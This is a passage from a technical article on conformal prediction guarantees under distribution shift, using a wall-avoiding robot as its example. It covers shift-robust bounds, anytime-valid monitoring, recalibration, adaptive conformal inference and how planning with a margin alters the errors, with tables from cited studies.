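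All of these limits can cover covariate and conditional shift together, but a single limit for both can waste information. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) criticises joint limits for this and gets more efficient bounds by treating the two kinds of shift separately. If the robot's engineers know that ramps will make up 30% of steps, they can reweight the residuals to match and use the limit only for changes in how the robot slides. A joint total variation limit would have to include the 27 percentage points from the ramps, which would make the threshold infinite.

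### Where the size of the shift comes from

The main objection to these guarantees is that the allowed size of the shift is a guess. The calibration data come from the old conditions, so they cannot show how far the next building will differ. Cauchois and colleagues describe how to choose the right level of robustness as perhaps the most glaring open question of their work.

Past shifts give an idea of plausible sizes. Cauchois and colleagues calibrated image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on new images that other researchers had collected by carefully repeating the original procedures. On the new images, coverage was 88% instead of 95% for CIFAR-10 and 80% instead of 90% for ImageNet. Solving the three bounds for the shift gives the smallest size that could explain each drop. For CIFAR-10, this is an ε of 0.07, a B of 2.4 or a χ² of 0.10, and for ImageNet an ε of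 0.10, a B of 2 or a χ² of 0.11. Even these careful repetitions produced total variation distances above 0.05, which is too large for any finite threshold to guarantee 95% coverage.

The size of a shift can vary widely. For the engineering benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, the same calculation uses the rise in the ordinary threshold's average exceedance rate to give a χ² of at least 0.13 under the soft shift and at least 6 under the hard shift.

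A manufacturer with data from many buildings can calculate the chance that a new building lies further from the calibration data than all the earlier ones. If the new building is exchangeable with the earlier ones, that chance is one in 20 with 19 earlier buildings and one in four with three. The distances must be accurate for this to hold. A manufacturer with residuals from 19 buildings might do better to calibrate on those buildings directly.

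It helps to measure the distance on the residuals rather than the inputs. If the new building has blue walls, a classifier can separate every new image from every old one, and the total variation distance between the images is 1, even if the robot's errors are the same. For the bound, engineers need only the largest difference in exceedance rate over all thresholds, which they can estimate with the DKW inequality. But the estimate is imprecise. With 1,000 residuals from each of two buildings and 95% confidence overall, the upper limit on this difference is at least 8.6 percentage points, even if the two samples are identical. The engineers also need measured outcomes from both buildings, so they can use this method only after a shift has happened.

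Cauchois and colleagues instead look for variation within the calibration data, reasoning that future data may shift at least as much as existing data vary. They consider slabs, regions of the input space between two parallel planes, that contain at least a given share of the examples. One version of their method draws random directions for the planes and raises the threshold until, in most directions, the worst-covered slab reaches the target coverage. Another uses half the data to find the direction in which residuals grow fastest and sets the threshold on the other half. The method then finds the largest ρ at which the threshold still gives the target coverage.

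With these choices of ρ, coverage on the new image sets was consistently higher than with the ordinary threshold, and the prediction sets were not much larger. Cauchois and colleagues still call the approach heuristic. It can find a poorly covered region only if the calibration data contain one, and a slab that must hold a third of the data would average the robot's ramps with many easier steps.

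Instead of choosing a size for the shift, the engineers can report the largest shift for which their threshold still holds. For the corridors with a fixed margin of 5 cm, the Clopper–Pearson limit on the old rate was 2.9% with 95% confidence. If the operator can accept a 5% rate, the margin holds for any shift with an ε of up to 0.021, a B of up to 1.7 or a χ² of up to 0.016. If 10% is acceptable, the limits are 0.071, 3.4 and 0.18. The operator can compare these figures with past shifts. The shifts to the new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images had a χ² of at least 0.10, and a shift with a χ² of 0.10 could break the 5% claim but not the 10% claim. The operator still has to judge whether the shift in the new building will be small enough.

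### A test on language models

*C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) compares a total-variation bound with observed coverage. Its method saves computation when training a language model by reinforcement learning. The model generates several answers to each question and stops when they agree enough, according to a threshold set using 200 held-out questions. Each question's score measures how far down the correct answer comes when the sampled answers are ordered by frequency, and coverage is the share of questions whose score is within the threshold.

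They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and calibrated it on the same set with a target coverage of 88%. They then measured coverage on harder questions.

| Test questions | Estimated distance | Lower bound on coverage | Observed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0 | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.06 | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| MATH-500 | 0.15 | 72.5% | 76.8% |
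| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.29 | 58.5% | 70.4% |

Observed coverage exceeded the bound every time. The margin of 2.1 points on MATH-Algebra is only about one standard error, since the test sets had 200 to 400 questions. Another table in the paper gives 83.8% coverage on GSM8K for the same kind of model at the same training step, which does not match the 87.9% here.

The estimated distances are a more serious weakness. Fayyazi and colleagues derived them from three features of the questions, but do not describe the estimator. The features were how often the model solved the questions, how much its response length varied, and how many words the questions shared with the calibration questions. The theorem requires an upper limit on the distance between the full distributions, or at least between the score distributions, but the distance between a few features can be much smaller.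 Almost anyone could tell a school mathematics problem from a graduate science question, so the full distance between GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond must be close to 1, and at that distance the bound would guarantee nothing.

The distance between the scores could be 0.29. It must be at least about 0.175, because coverage fell by 17.5 points, but the three features do not provide an upper limit. The comparison therefore shows only that coverage fell by less than the estimated distance in three cases, which does not confirm the guarantee. Measuring the distance between the scores would require the correct answers to the new questions, and with those the researchers could measure coverage directly.

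## Checking and recalibrating the threshold after deployment

Once the robot is running in the new building, the engineers can measure some of its errors there and compare them with the claim. To do this, they need labelled cases, where they know both the prediction and the actual outcome, but they don't need to assume anything about the size or kind of the shift.

### One test on fresh cases

Suppose the engineers had set the threshold at the 996th of their 1,000 residuals, with the claim that at most 1% of errors exceed it. In the new building they measure the error on 100 independently chosen steps, and four errors exceed the threshold. If the true rate were 1%, the probability of four or more would be

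P( Bin(100, 0.01) ≥ 4 ) = 0.018

and it would be smaller still if the true rate were lower. So either an unusual coincidence has occurred or the claim is false in the new building. The test doesn't show why. The building may differ from the old one, or the original calibration set may have been one of the unlucky 5% that the 95% confidence level allows for.

A test this small misses many real increases. If the rate has tripled to 3%, four or more exceedances occur only 35% of the time. Finding no exceedances in 100 cases also proves little, because a true rate of up to 3.0% is compatible with that result at 95% confidence.

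### Why daily tests raise false alarms

The false-alarm probability of 0.018 applies to a single test. If the engineers test 100 new steps every day and the true rate stays at exactly 1%, they have a 43% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days and a 99.9% chance within a year. Even if the true rate is 0.5%, the chance over a year is 46%. Testing a running total of all the steps each day does not solve the problem, because every daily test is another chance for a false alarm.

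The engineers could instead spread a false-alarm probability of 5% over the 365 tests of a year. An alarm would then require seven exceedances in one day. If the rate rose to 3%, this would happen on about 3% of days, so the alarm would come after about a month and more than 3,000 measured steps. The test is slow because it uses no data from earlier days.

### Betting against the claim

A betting test accumulates evidence and still allows the engineers to look at any time. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets, before each case, that the error will exceed the threshold. Let Mₜ be 1 if it does and 0 if not, and let b be the claimed maximum rate. With a stake λ between 0 and 1/b, the gambler's wealth after case t is

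Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ · [ 1 + λ(Mₜ − b) ]

For b = 1% and λ = 2, each exceedance multiplies the wealth by 2.98 and every other case multiplies it by 0.98. At a true rate of 1%, the average factor is 0.01 × 2.98 + 0.99 × 0.98 = 1, and at a lower rate it is below 1, so the gambler cannot expect to gain while the claim is true. Mathematicians call a process like this a martingale if its expected value stays constant, and a supermartingale if it stays constant or falls.

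The engineers raise the alarm when the wealth first reaches 1/δ. The probability of a false alarm is then at most δ, however long the monitoring lasts. To see why, suppose the gambler stops betting at that moment and keeps the money. The expected wealth at any later time is still at most 1, so by Markov's inequality the probability of holding 1/δ or more is at most δ. Jean Ville published this result, known as Ville's inequality, in 1939. Statisticians call a test with this property anytime-valid.

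With δ = 5%, the alarm is triggered when the wealth reaches 20. Five exceedances in the first 100 cases are enough to trigger it, and so are four in the first 71. If the exceedance rate is 3% from the start, the alarm takes about 260 cases on average.

The stake affects how quickly the monitor detects a rise, but not the monitor's validity, provided the engineers fix the stake before they see the outcome. With λ = 2, the wealth grows in the long run only if the true rate is above about 1.8%, so the monitor could miss a rise to 1.5%. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) instead adjusts the stake to past outcomes. In its simulations of a small excess, this raised the detection rate from 5% with the best fixed stake to 34%.

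A long quiet period can also delay the alarm. After 10,000 cases at a rate of exactly 1%, a gambler who always stakes λ = 2 has almost nothing left. If the rate then rises to 3%, the alarm takes about 7,200 further cases. The remedy is to divide the initial unit among many gamblers who start at different times. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, choose shares that shrink very slowly as the starting time gets later. With these shares, the gambler who starts at case 10,001 has less than a millionth of a unit, but reaches 20 after at most about 1,300 cases on average. Liu and colleagues also prove that if the probability of ever raising a false alarm must stay below a fixed level, the delay has to grow at least with the logarithm of the time before the shift.

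The claim can also be wrong by chance, and Dubey and Huo prove that the total false-alarm probability is at most the sum of the two error probabilities. With 95% confidence in the claim and an alarm at a wealth of 20, that total is at most 10%. The monitor must also use the miss rate that the calibration set guarantees, which they call the allowance. Using 100 questions, they set thresholds for an average miss rate of 10%, but at the confidence they wanted they could guarantee only that the rate was at most 17.5%. An increase in the miss rate from 9% to 15% stays within that guarantee, so their monitor is not designed to detect it.

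### How quickly monitors react

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) tests a monitor for models that predict a whole probability distribution. For each case, the monitor computes the predicted probability of an outcome no larger than the actual one, then ranks that probability among those from all earlier cases. If the model's errors keep the same pattern, every rank is equally likely. The monitor checks for a change by betting that some ranks will occur more often than others.

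Farran ran the detector on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after it. At a nominal false-alarm level of 5%, the detector raised false alarms in 3.8% of the streams and detected the change in all the others. The table compares it with ADWIN, an older method that adapts the length of its comparison window.

| | Farran's monitor | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in 2,500 cases | 3.8% | 0.9% |
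| Mean delay, abrupt change | 77 cases | 27 cases |
| Mean delay, gradual change | 189 cases | 27 cases |
| Mean delay, change that starts in part of the input space | 1,919 cases | 115 cases |

ADWIN did better on every measure here, but its false-alarm rate was observed over 2,500 cases and isn't guaranteed for a stream of unlimited length. Four of the other six methods raised false alarms in more than 90% of the streams, though Farran ran all of them with default settings. Farran's monitor also responds to any change in the pattern of errors, including an improvement, and raises no alarm if a model was wrong in a stable way from the start. It therefore doesn't directly test a claimed exceedance rate.

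Dubey and Huo's monitor raises an alarm when the miss rate exceeds an allowance, but it can be slow when the excess is small. With an allowance of 15.5%, the median delay was 3,047 questions when the miss rate was 4 percentage points above the allowance and 687 when it was 15 points above. In a test with a language model answering multiple-choice questions, the monitor raised the alarm within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs with a harmful shift. It raised no alarms in the 222 runs with a harmless shift or no shift.

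### Late and missing labels

All of these error monitors need measured outcomes. The engineers calibrated the robot with a tracking system, which a customer's building may not have. In other applications, the outcome arrives late. A prediction of concrete's 28-day strength can't be checked for four weeks, and the bound may fail in the meantime.

A delay that doesn't depend on the outcome only postpones the alarm. Dubey and Huo simulated seven patterns of such delays, and the false alarm rate stayed at about 2%, below the 5% limit. Delays that do depend on the outcome can bias the count. If staff measure the robot's position only after it has touched a wall, large errors are overrepresented. If they discard runs in which the tracking system lost the robot, large errors may be missing. Engineers can avoid both biases by choosing at random, in advance, which steps to measure.

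Without labels, they can still monitor the inputs. Liu and colleagues compare the model's uncertainty about each image with its uncertainty on a fixed reference set of 1,000 images. After 8,000 normal images, their monitor needed a median of 51 more images to detect corrupted ones, compared with 245 for an earlier method. An input monitor would also react to harmless changes, such as blue walls, and would miss worn tyres.

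*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines a monitor of the inputs with a monitor of the errors. When the inputs change, the error monitor reweights the earlier data by estimated likelihood ratios, so a mild covariate shift need not set it off. If the error monitor raises an alarm while the inputs look unchanged, the likely cause is a conditional shift, though this diagnosis requires labels. In the paper's example, a model predicts the risk of sepsis from a patient's age. A shift towards younger patients, whose risk is easier to predict, raises no alarm, but a new microbe that is especially dangerous to children raises one.

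### A new threshold and a rescaled uncertainty estimate

The most direct response to an alarm is to collect new residuals in the new building and apply the rank rule to them. This restores the original guarantee for the new conditions, whatever caused the shift. With 300 new steps, α = 5% and 99% confidence, up to six residuals may lie above the threshold. This method doesn't use the old residuals, and the guarantee holds only until conditions change again.

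Fresh calibration data must come from the conditions in which the model now runs. In one of Dubey and Huo's experiments, questions drifted from biology and history to philosophy, and the system switched to another model as evidence of excess misses grew. The new calibration questions had not been used before, but they still came from biology and history. The miss rate was about 21% before the switch and 21% to 22% after it, above the allowed 17.5%.

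Engineers may prefer to correct the model's stated uncertainty σ(x), for example by multiplying it by a factor fitted to new data. If they choose this factor by the rank rule, they are setting a new threshold for the scaled residual. Other ways of fitting it guarantee nothing about exceedances. Suppose they scale σ to match the observed standard deviation and set the bound at 2.58σ. Normal errors exceed this bound 1% of the time, but errors from a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, exceed it 2.1% of the time. The engineers therefore still need separate held-out data to compute the residuals scaled by the corrected σ(x) and set the threshold.

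Using separate data to fit a correction and to set the threshold matters more when the correction has many parameters. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) keeps an old classifier unchanged and splits a small set of newly labelled cases in two. The first part is used to train an "audit" model to predict whether the classifier's answer will be right. The second is used to set the threshold for a score that depends on the audit model's output. The result has the marginal guarantee in the new conditions, even if the audit model is poor. A good audit model widens the prediction sets for inputs on which the old classifier tends to fail, so fewer of the errors fall on those inputs. A second version groups inputs by the audit model's output and gives a guarantee for each group. If the audit model assigns many inputs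 to the wrong group, the guarantee weakens for the inputs on which the classifier is truly reliable or unreliable.

### Replacing the model

A threshold applies only to the model and error measure used to compute it. If the engineers replace the network, they can't use the ranks of the old network's residuals to bound the new network's errors, even if the building has not changed.

Dubey and Huo measured the effect with two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, which have 1.5 billion and 0.5 billion parameters. The system returned a set of plausible answers to each multiple-choice question, and a miss was a set without the correct answer. The target miss rate was 10%. After the replacement, they scored 100 new calibration questions with the incoming model, which is the correct method, and compared this with incorrectly scoring the same questions with the outgoing model. They also tested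 two older, smaller models, GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2.

| Replacement | Miss rate before | After, threshold from the new model | After, threshold from the old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B by Qwen 0.5B | 8.9% | 8.9% | 15.4% |
| Qwen 0.5B by Qwen 1.5B | 11.9% | 7.5% | 5.4% |
| GPT-2 by DistilGPT-2 | 13.1% | 13.1% | 13.7% |

In the first row, the smaller model needed an average threshold of 5.58, but the threshold from the larger model's scores was 4.92, which was too low. In the second row, the same difference made the inherited threshold higher than necessary. An upgrade is not always safe, since a better model can also produce scores on a larger scale. The difference was small for the last two models, probably because their scores were closer in scale.

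These figures are averages over 200 simulated runs on fixed pools of questions. Dubey and Huo did not keep the results of individual runs, so the uncertainty of the difference between 8.9% and 15.4% is unknown. Their monitor raised no alarm in any of the runs that averaged a 15.4% miss rate, because the allowance was 17.5%. A new model therefore still needs to be calibrated, even if it is monitored.

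The robot's engineers may not need new runs to recalibrate the threshold for the new network. If they kept the images and measured positions from the 1,000 calibration steps, and did not use them to train or choose the new network, they can compute its residuals on those same steps. This works only if the building and the robot have not changed.

### Rolling windows

When conditions change slowly, engineers often recalibrate on only the most recent residuals. For example, *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) predicted the volatility of share prices from the last 1,250 trading days, about five years. A short window of residuals gives an unstable threshold, while a long one includes residuals from conditions that no longer hold.

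Suppose the exceedance rate of any fixed threshold rises by at most one percentage point every 1,000 steps. The residuals in a window of w independent steps are on average w/2 steps old, so drift can raise the exceedance rate by as much as w/2,000 percentage points. With α = 5%, chance adds a standard deviation of about 21.8/√w percentage points.

| Window | Added by drift, at most | Standard deviation from chance |
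|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.05 points | 2.2 points |
| 800 steps | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 10,000 steps | 5 points | 0.2 points |

The sum of the two is smallest with a window of about 800 steps. If the drift were ten times as fast, the best window would be about 170 steps, and the sum would rise from 1.2 to 2.5 points. The engineers rarely know how fast the drift is, and without a limit on its speed, a rolling window has no guarantee.

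If the data distribution doesn't drift, there is no reason to discard old residuals. Angelopoulos and colleagues consider a conformal method that uses all earlier data to recalibrate before each prediction. Although each case affects every later threshold, exchangeability makes exceedances at different times independent. The observed frequency of exceedances therefore settles near the target over a long period.

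### Dividing δ among repeated recalibrations

Each new threshold has a chance δ of being too low. With 100 independent recalibrations at δ = 5%, the probability that at least one threshold is too low is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. To make all the thresholds valid together, engineers have to divide δ among the rounds. By the union bound, if each of 100 rounds uses δ = 0.05%, the probability that any threshold is too low is at most 5%, even if the rounds depend on each other.

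With 50 monthly recalibrations on 1,000 fresh residuals each, the threshold moves up by only nine ranks, the same increase as for 50 candidate models.

If the number of rounds is unknown, the shares can shrink. Dubey and Huo give round r the share

δᵣ = 6δ / (π²r²)

These shares add up to δ over infinitely many rounds, and the first round gets about 61% of the total. With δ = 5%, the hundredth round's share is three in a million, which still allows at least 20 of 1,000 residuals to lie above the threshold.

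Every calibration attempt has to count, including those the engineers discard. Otherwise they could repeat the calibration until they got a low threshold and report only that one. The monitor's false-alarm probability also has to account for every recalibration. If the gambler gets a new unit of money after each one, each restart adds another chance for a false alarm. Dubey and Huo avoid this by carrying over the gambler's wealth and replacing only the old allowance with the new one.

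### Recalibrating on the data that raised the alarm

The labelled cases that the engineers already have when the alarm comes are a poor basis for the new threshold. They are not a random sample of current conditions, for two reasons.

The recent residuals used to recalibrate a threshold after an alarm usually include cases from before the shift. Suppose the standard deviation of normally distributed errors grew by half and the alarm came 250 steps later. If the engineers recalibrate on the last 1,000 steps, 750 of the residuals come from the old conditions. If they set the threshold so that 5% of these 1,000 residuals exceed it, about 13% of residuals will exceed it under the new conditions.

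The second problem is that the engineers are using these data because the alarm went off. If the alarm was false, the recent cases happened to contain unusually many large errors, so the new threshold will tend to be too high. This is safe but wastes space. Lowering the threshold after a period with few exceedances is dangerous, because the engineers are then partly mistaking luck for an improvement.

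Using the same cases to choose a new model and set its threshold makes the bound even less reliable. Dubey and Huo simulated 100 equally good candidates, chose the one with the lowest threshold on 200 calibration cases, and kept that threshold. The average miss rate was 15.9% instead of the intended 10%. When they reset the threshold on fresh calibration cases after choosing the model, the average was 9.9%.

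The engineers can still use the alarm data to find the cause, choose a replacement model or refit σ(x). They should then set the threshold on cases they collect after these decisions. The alarm may determine when this collection starts, because the alarm depends only on earlier cases.

### Moving the threshold after every observation

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI), the method that Gibbs and Candès introduced in the same paper, adjusts the threshold after each outcome. It keeps a working level αₜ, which starts at the target α, and uses as threshold the value that a share αₜ of the available residuals exceed. After each outcome, the level changes by

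αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − Mₜ)

where Mₜ is again 1 for an exceedance and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. For α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, an exceedance lowers the level by 0.0095, which raises the threshold. Every other outcome increases the level by 0.0005. If 5% of errors exceed the threshold, the two movements cancel out on average.

The level can leave the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the threshold is infinite, so no error can exceed it. Above 1, the bound is empty and every outcome counts as an exceedance. These two rules are enough to prove a limit on how frequently exceedances occur in the long run.

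1. If αₜ is below 0, there is no exceedance, so the level rises. If it is above 1, there is an exceedance, so the level falls.
2. A single step changes the level by less than γ. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
3. Let N be the number of exceedances in T steps. Adding up all the changes gives a total change in the level of γ(Tα − N).
4. Starting from α₁, the level can change by at most max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ. Dividing by γT gives

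| N/T − α | ≤ ( max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ ) / (γT)

The proof contains no probabilities, so the result holds for any sequence of errors, including one that an adversary chooses. For 1,000 steps, α = α₁ = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, the limit is 0.96/10 = 0.096, so the observed frequency could differ from 5% by up to 9.6 percentage points.

The same proof gives a much tighter limit on excess exceedances, which are what matter for a safety bound. Too many exceedances push the level down, and it can fall only from 0.05 to −0.01. The exceedance frequency can therefore be above 5% by at most 0.06/10, or 0.6 percentage points, so no more than 56 of the 1,000 errors can exceed their thresholds. The 9.6-point limit applies only to how far the frequency can fall below 5%, and it has no effect because the frequency cannot fall by more than 5 points.

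ACI can meet this guarantee because it may return an infinite threshold. Six exceedances in a row lower the level from 0.05 to −0.007, which makes the threshold infinite for the next 14 steps. In an extreme case, a new floor coating makes every error larger than all the residuals ACI uses, and nobody adds new residuals. ACI then eventually repeats a cycle of 19 infinite thresholds and one finite threshold that the error exceeds, so the exceedance frequency is the guaranteed 5% even though every finite bound is wrong.

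### What the long-run frequency leaves open

A rule that ignores the data can satisfy the same guarantee. Suppose it repeatedly returns 19 infinite bounds followed by one empty bound. One outcome in every 20 then lies outside its bound, so the exceedance frequency after 1,000 steps is exactly 5%. At any time, the number of exceedances differs from 5% of the steps by at most 0.95, while the guarantee for ACI allows a difference of up to 96.

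*Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes such a rule as a baseline for checking coverage measurements. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes a similar rule that uses the maximum and minimum radius. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) points out that a correct long-run frequency does not ensure reliable coverage at any particular time. The two-probability claim for the robot concerns the next independent step, and ACI's bound gives no guarantee for that step.

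ACI usually behaves much better than the cyclic rule because its thresholds depend on the residuals. Gibbs and Candès applied it to daily volatility forecasts with a 90% target and γ = 0.005. They examined 12 shares and gave detailed results for four where a fixed level had clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. ACI's coverage over 500-day periods stayed within the variation expected from independent exceedances at a rate of 10%. The proof guarantees only that coverage over an arbitrary 500 days deviates from the target by at most 40 percentage points.

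Guarantees stronger than a long-run frequency need further assumptions. In their original paper, Gibbs and Candès bounded the error at individual times, but only for a known amount of shift, data from a particular kind of random process and a fixed model. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) removes these three assumptions and bounds coverage over shorter periods, provided coverage changes smoothly with the level. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also recomputes past residuals so that the bounds adapt sooner. It still guarantees only the long-run frequency, because the proof depends on the update of αₜ alone.

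ACI's tight control of the exceedance frequency makes its threshold less accurate when conditions are stable. Even with a perfect threshold, whose true exceedance rate is exactly 5%, the observed frequency over 1,000 steps would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. ACI corrects this chance variation as if it were an error in the threshold. If the robot goes 100 steps without an exceedance by chance, the level rises from 5% to 10%, and the threshold becomes too low.

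Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, show when this cost is unavoidable. They require the frequency to stay within a constant times T^(−β) of its target on every possible sequence. If β is at most 1/2, the rate at which chance variation shrinks, a method can meet this requirement and still match ordinary conformal prediction on independent data, up to a constant factor. If β is above 1/2, every method that meets the requirement must make larger errors in its current exceedance rate. ACI with a constant step size has β = 1. They also describe a method that follows the ordinary threshold and intervenes only when the frequency is about to break the limit.

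In robotics, an infinite threshold may be unusable. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) applies ACI to the errors of a robot's world model and caps the threshold at a value from earlier calibration runs. With the cap, ACI's proof is no longer enough, because an error can exceed the threshold even when the level is below 0. The paper's guarantee adds an allowance for such errors and holds only with a stated probability, for runs that are exchangeable with the calibration runs. The cap therefore brings back the exchangeability assumption that ACI was meant to avoid, and the guarantee does not cover a slippery floor if the calibration runs had none.

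ACI can also hide a shift from an operator who watches only the exceedance rate. Dubey and Huo ran such an adaptive method and a fixed threshold on the same language-model scores. When the questions changed to philosophy, the fixed threshold's miss rate rose to 48.6%, while the adaptive method's was 10.7%, compared with 10.1% without the shift. The adaptive method's answer sets also stayed almost the same size, growing from 8.84 to 8.89 of ten options. Engineers using ACI can keep recording how often errors exceed the original fixed threshold, which needs no additional labels.

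## Using the bound to choose actions

The engineers wanted the 4 cm threshold so that the robot's planner, the program that picks the motor commands, could keep the robot far enough from walls. But the planner's choices also determine which errors the robot will make. Once the planner uses the threshold, the 1,000 calibration steps may no longer represent the steps that follow.

### A margin around the predicted position

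The planner rejects every command whose predicted position is less than the threshold q from a wall. If the prediction error is at most q, the robot can't end up beyond the wall. More generally, let c(x) be a safety measure that is negative in unsafe states and changes by at most L per unit of distance. The planner must then require c(predicted state) ≥ L·q. For the distance to the nearest wall, L is 1.

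A larger margin leaves less room to move. In a passage with 4.5 cm to spare on each side of the robot, a 4 cm margin leaves a strip 1 cm wide for the predicted positions. A 5 cm margin leaves no room, so the robot has to stop or take another route.

Some controllers apply the margin to velocities instead. They use a control barrier function h(x), which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. If the model predicts the velocity v̂(x, u) for command u, and the velocity error is at most r, the controller allows only commands for which

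∇h(x)·v̂(x, u) − ‖∇h(x)‖·r ≥ −γh(x)

The left side is the lowest possible rate of change of h, which occurs if the error points straight at the edge. The condition lets h fall quickly far from the edge but more and more slowly close to it, so h never becomes negative.

In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) built such a margin into the controller of a 38-gram quadrotor that flew a figure of eight near two obstacles in a 7.6 m/s wind. The controller chose a command 100 times a second and updated the margin ten times a second from recent errors, giving less weight to older ones. Weights that depend only on age are not likelihood ratios, so the exact guarantee for the weighted quantile does not cover a change in the wind. The probability in their error bound also applies to a single state, not to a whole flight, which involves 6,000 commands per minute.

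### From one step to a whole run

Suppose a run has 100 steps and 1% of all steps have an error above the threshold. The union bound on the probability that a run contains such an error is 100 × 1% = 100%, which is uninformative. If the errors were independent, 63% of runs would contain one. If they were concentrated in the same few runs, as few as 1% of runs could contain one. We can't tell these cases apart from one residual per run.

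To lower the union bound to 5% of runs, the engineers need to show that errors exceed the threshold at a rate of at most 0.05% per step. At 95% confidence, this requires 5,990 independent residuals, even if they set the threshold at the largest residual. With their 1,000 residuals and a threshold of 11 cm, they can show a rate of at most 0.46% at 99% confidence. By the union bound, errors above 11 cm could then occur in as many as 46% of runs.

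It is better to measure every step of a run and keep only the largest error:

S = max(R₁, R₂, …, R₁₀₀)

S is within the threshold exactly when all 100 errors are. The values of S from separate runs are independent, however strongly the errors within a run depend on each other, so the binomial rank rule applies to them. With confidence 1 − δ, at most a share α of new runs will contain an error above the threshold that the rule gives. For 95% confidence, the minimum sample size is again 59 for α = 5% and 299 for α = 1%, with each run counting as one observation. If the engineers had tracked every step of their 1,000 runs, they could have used the 966th smallest value of S as the threshold and claimed with 99% confidence that at most 5% of new runs would contain a larger error.

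Each run of 100 measurements now supplies only one residual. The threshold also has to be higher than 4 cm. If the errors within a run were independent, only 0.05% of steps could exceed it. If large errors tend to occur together, a lower threshold is enough, and ranking the maxima accounts for this automatically. The guarantee applies only to runs of up to 100 steps, because longer runs have more chances of a large error.

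An error larger than the margin may point away from the wall and cause no collision. The collision rate is therefore at most 5%, provided the planner always finds a command that respects the margin.

### The margin changes the policy

A policy is the rule that picks a command in each situation. The engineers collected their residuals under a policy without a margin, and adding one changes the policy. Suppose the robot used to take a narrow, dry passage. With a 5 cm margin, the planner treats that passage as blocked and sends the robot over the wet ramp. The prediction errors are larger there, even though the floor and the network haven't changed. If the engineers recalibrate, the higher threshold may change the route again.

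*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) shows that a correctly calibrated margin can make a safe system unsafe. In its example, a position x starts between 0 and 1 and must not fall below 0. The model predicts that x changes at the rate u, where u is the command. The true rate is −(1 + x)u, so x moves in the opposite direction from the prediction.

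During calibration, the command is always −0.3. The model predicts that x will fall, but x actually rises, and every run is safe. In 90% of these runs, the velocity error stays at or below 1.34 over two units of time. With r = 1.34 and γ = 0.5, the barrier condition requires a command of at least 1.34 − 0.5x. The model predicts that such a command will move x away from the edge, but it actually drives x below 0 in every run. The velocity error is above 2.5 from the start, so none of the new runs stay within the 1.34 bound.

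Few models get the direction of movement wrong, but the calibration and the barrier condition in the example are both correct. The example lacks only data from the policy that uses the margin.

### How planning selects the model's errors

A planner that picks the action with the best prediction tends to pick one whose prediction is too favourable. Suppose the robot's planner compares 20 commands and picks the one with the largest predicted distance from the wall. For any single command, the network has a 5% chance of overstating this distance by more than the threshold. If the true distances are all equal, the planner picks the command whose distance the network overstates most. That error exceeds the threshold whenever any of the 20 errors does, which happens 64% of the time if the errors are independent.

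The effect is smaller in practice, because similar commands have similar errors and some commands really are better than others. But a more thorough search can increase the effect, since it gives the planner more errors to choose from.

The engineers can calibrate on the commands that the planner chose. The residuals then include the effect of the selection, as long as nobody changes the planner or its margin. The engineers can't calibrate on the largest error among the 20 commands, because the robot can execute only one of them from any given position.

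*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bias in choosing between whole policies. Estimating each candidate's risk from old data and deploying the most ambitious one that looks safe favours candidates whose risk is underestimated. The paper's method instead starts with the most cautious candidate and moves towards more ambitious ones only as long as every candidate so far has met the risk limit.

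### Likelihood ratios between policies

If a new policy changes only how often each situation and command occurs, the engineers can reweight the old residuals. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, write the likelihood ratio for a state s and an action a as

w(s, a) = [ d_new(s) / d_old(s) ] · [ π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s) ]

where d(s) is how often the system is in state s and π(a | s) is how often the policy chooses action a there. The usual conditions for reweighting apply. In particular, the old policy must have tried every action that the new one uses. A planner that always picks the same command in a given situation easily violates this condition. The ratio of the action probabilities may be known, but to estimate how often each state will occur, the engineers need to run or simulate the new policy.

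Mittal and Gupta tested the weights on a released world model and 192 recorded one-step movements of a Franka robot arm. To create a shift, they drew calibration examples mostly from small movements and test examples mostly from large ones. They ran 50 trials, each time drawing 500 calibration and 10,000 test examples with replacement. The target coverage was 90%.

| Total variation distance | Coverage, ordinary threshold | Coverage, estimated weights | Coverage, weights capped at 5 | Effective sample size |
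|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 0.25 | 81.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 0.46 | 69.0% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| 0.64 | 55.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

The errors come from a physical robot, but the shift does not come from a new policy. The ratio depended only on the size of the movement, which was known, and the classifier used to estimate the ratio had exactly the right form. Estimating a ratio from camera images would be much harder.

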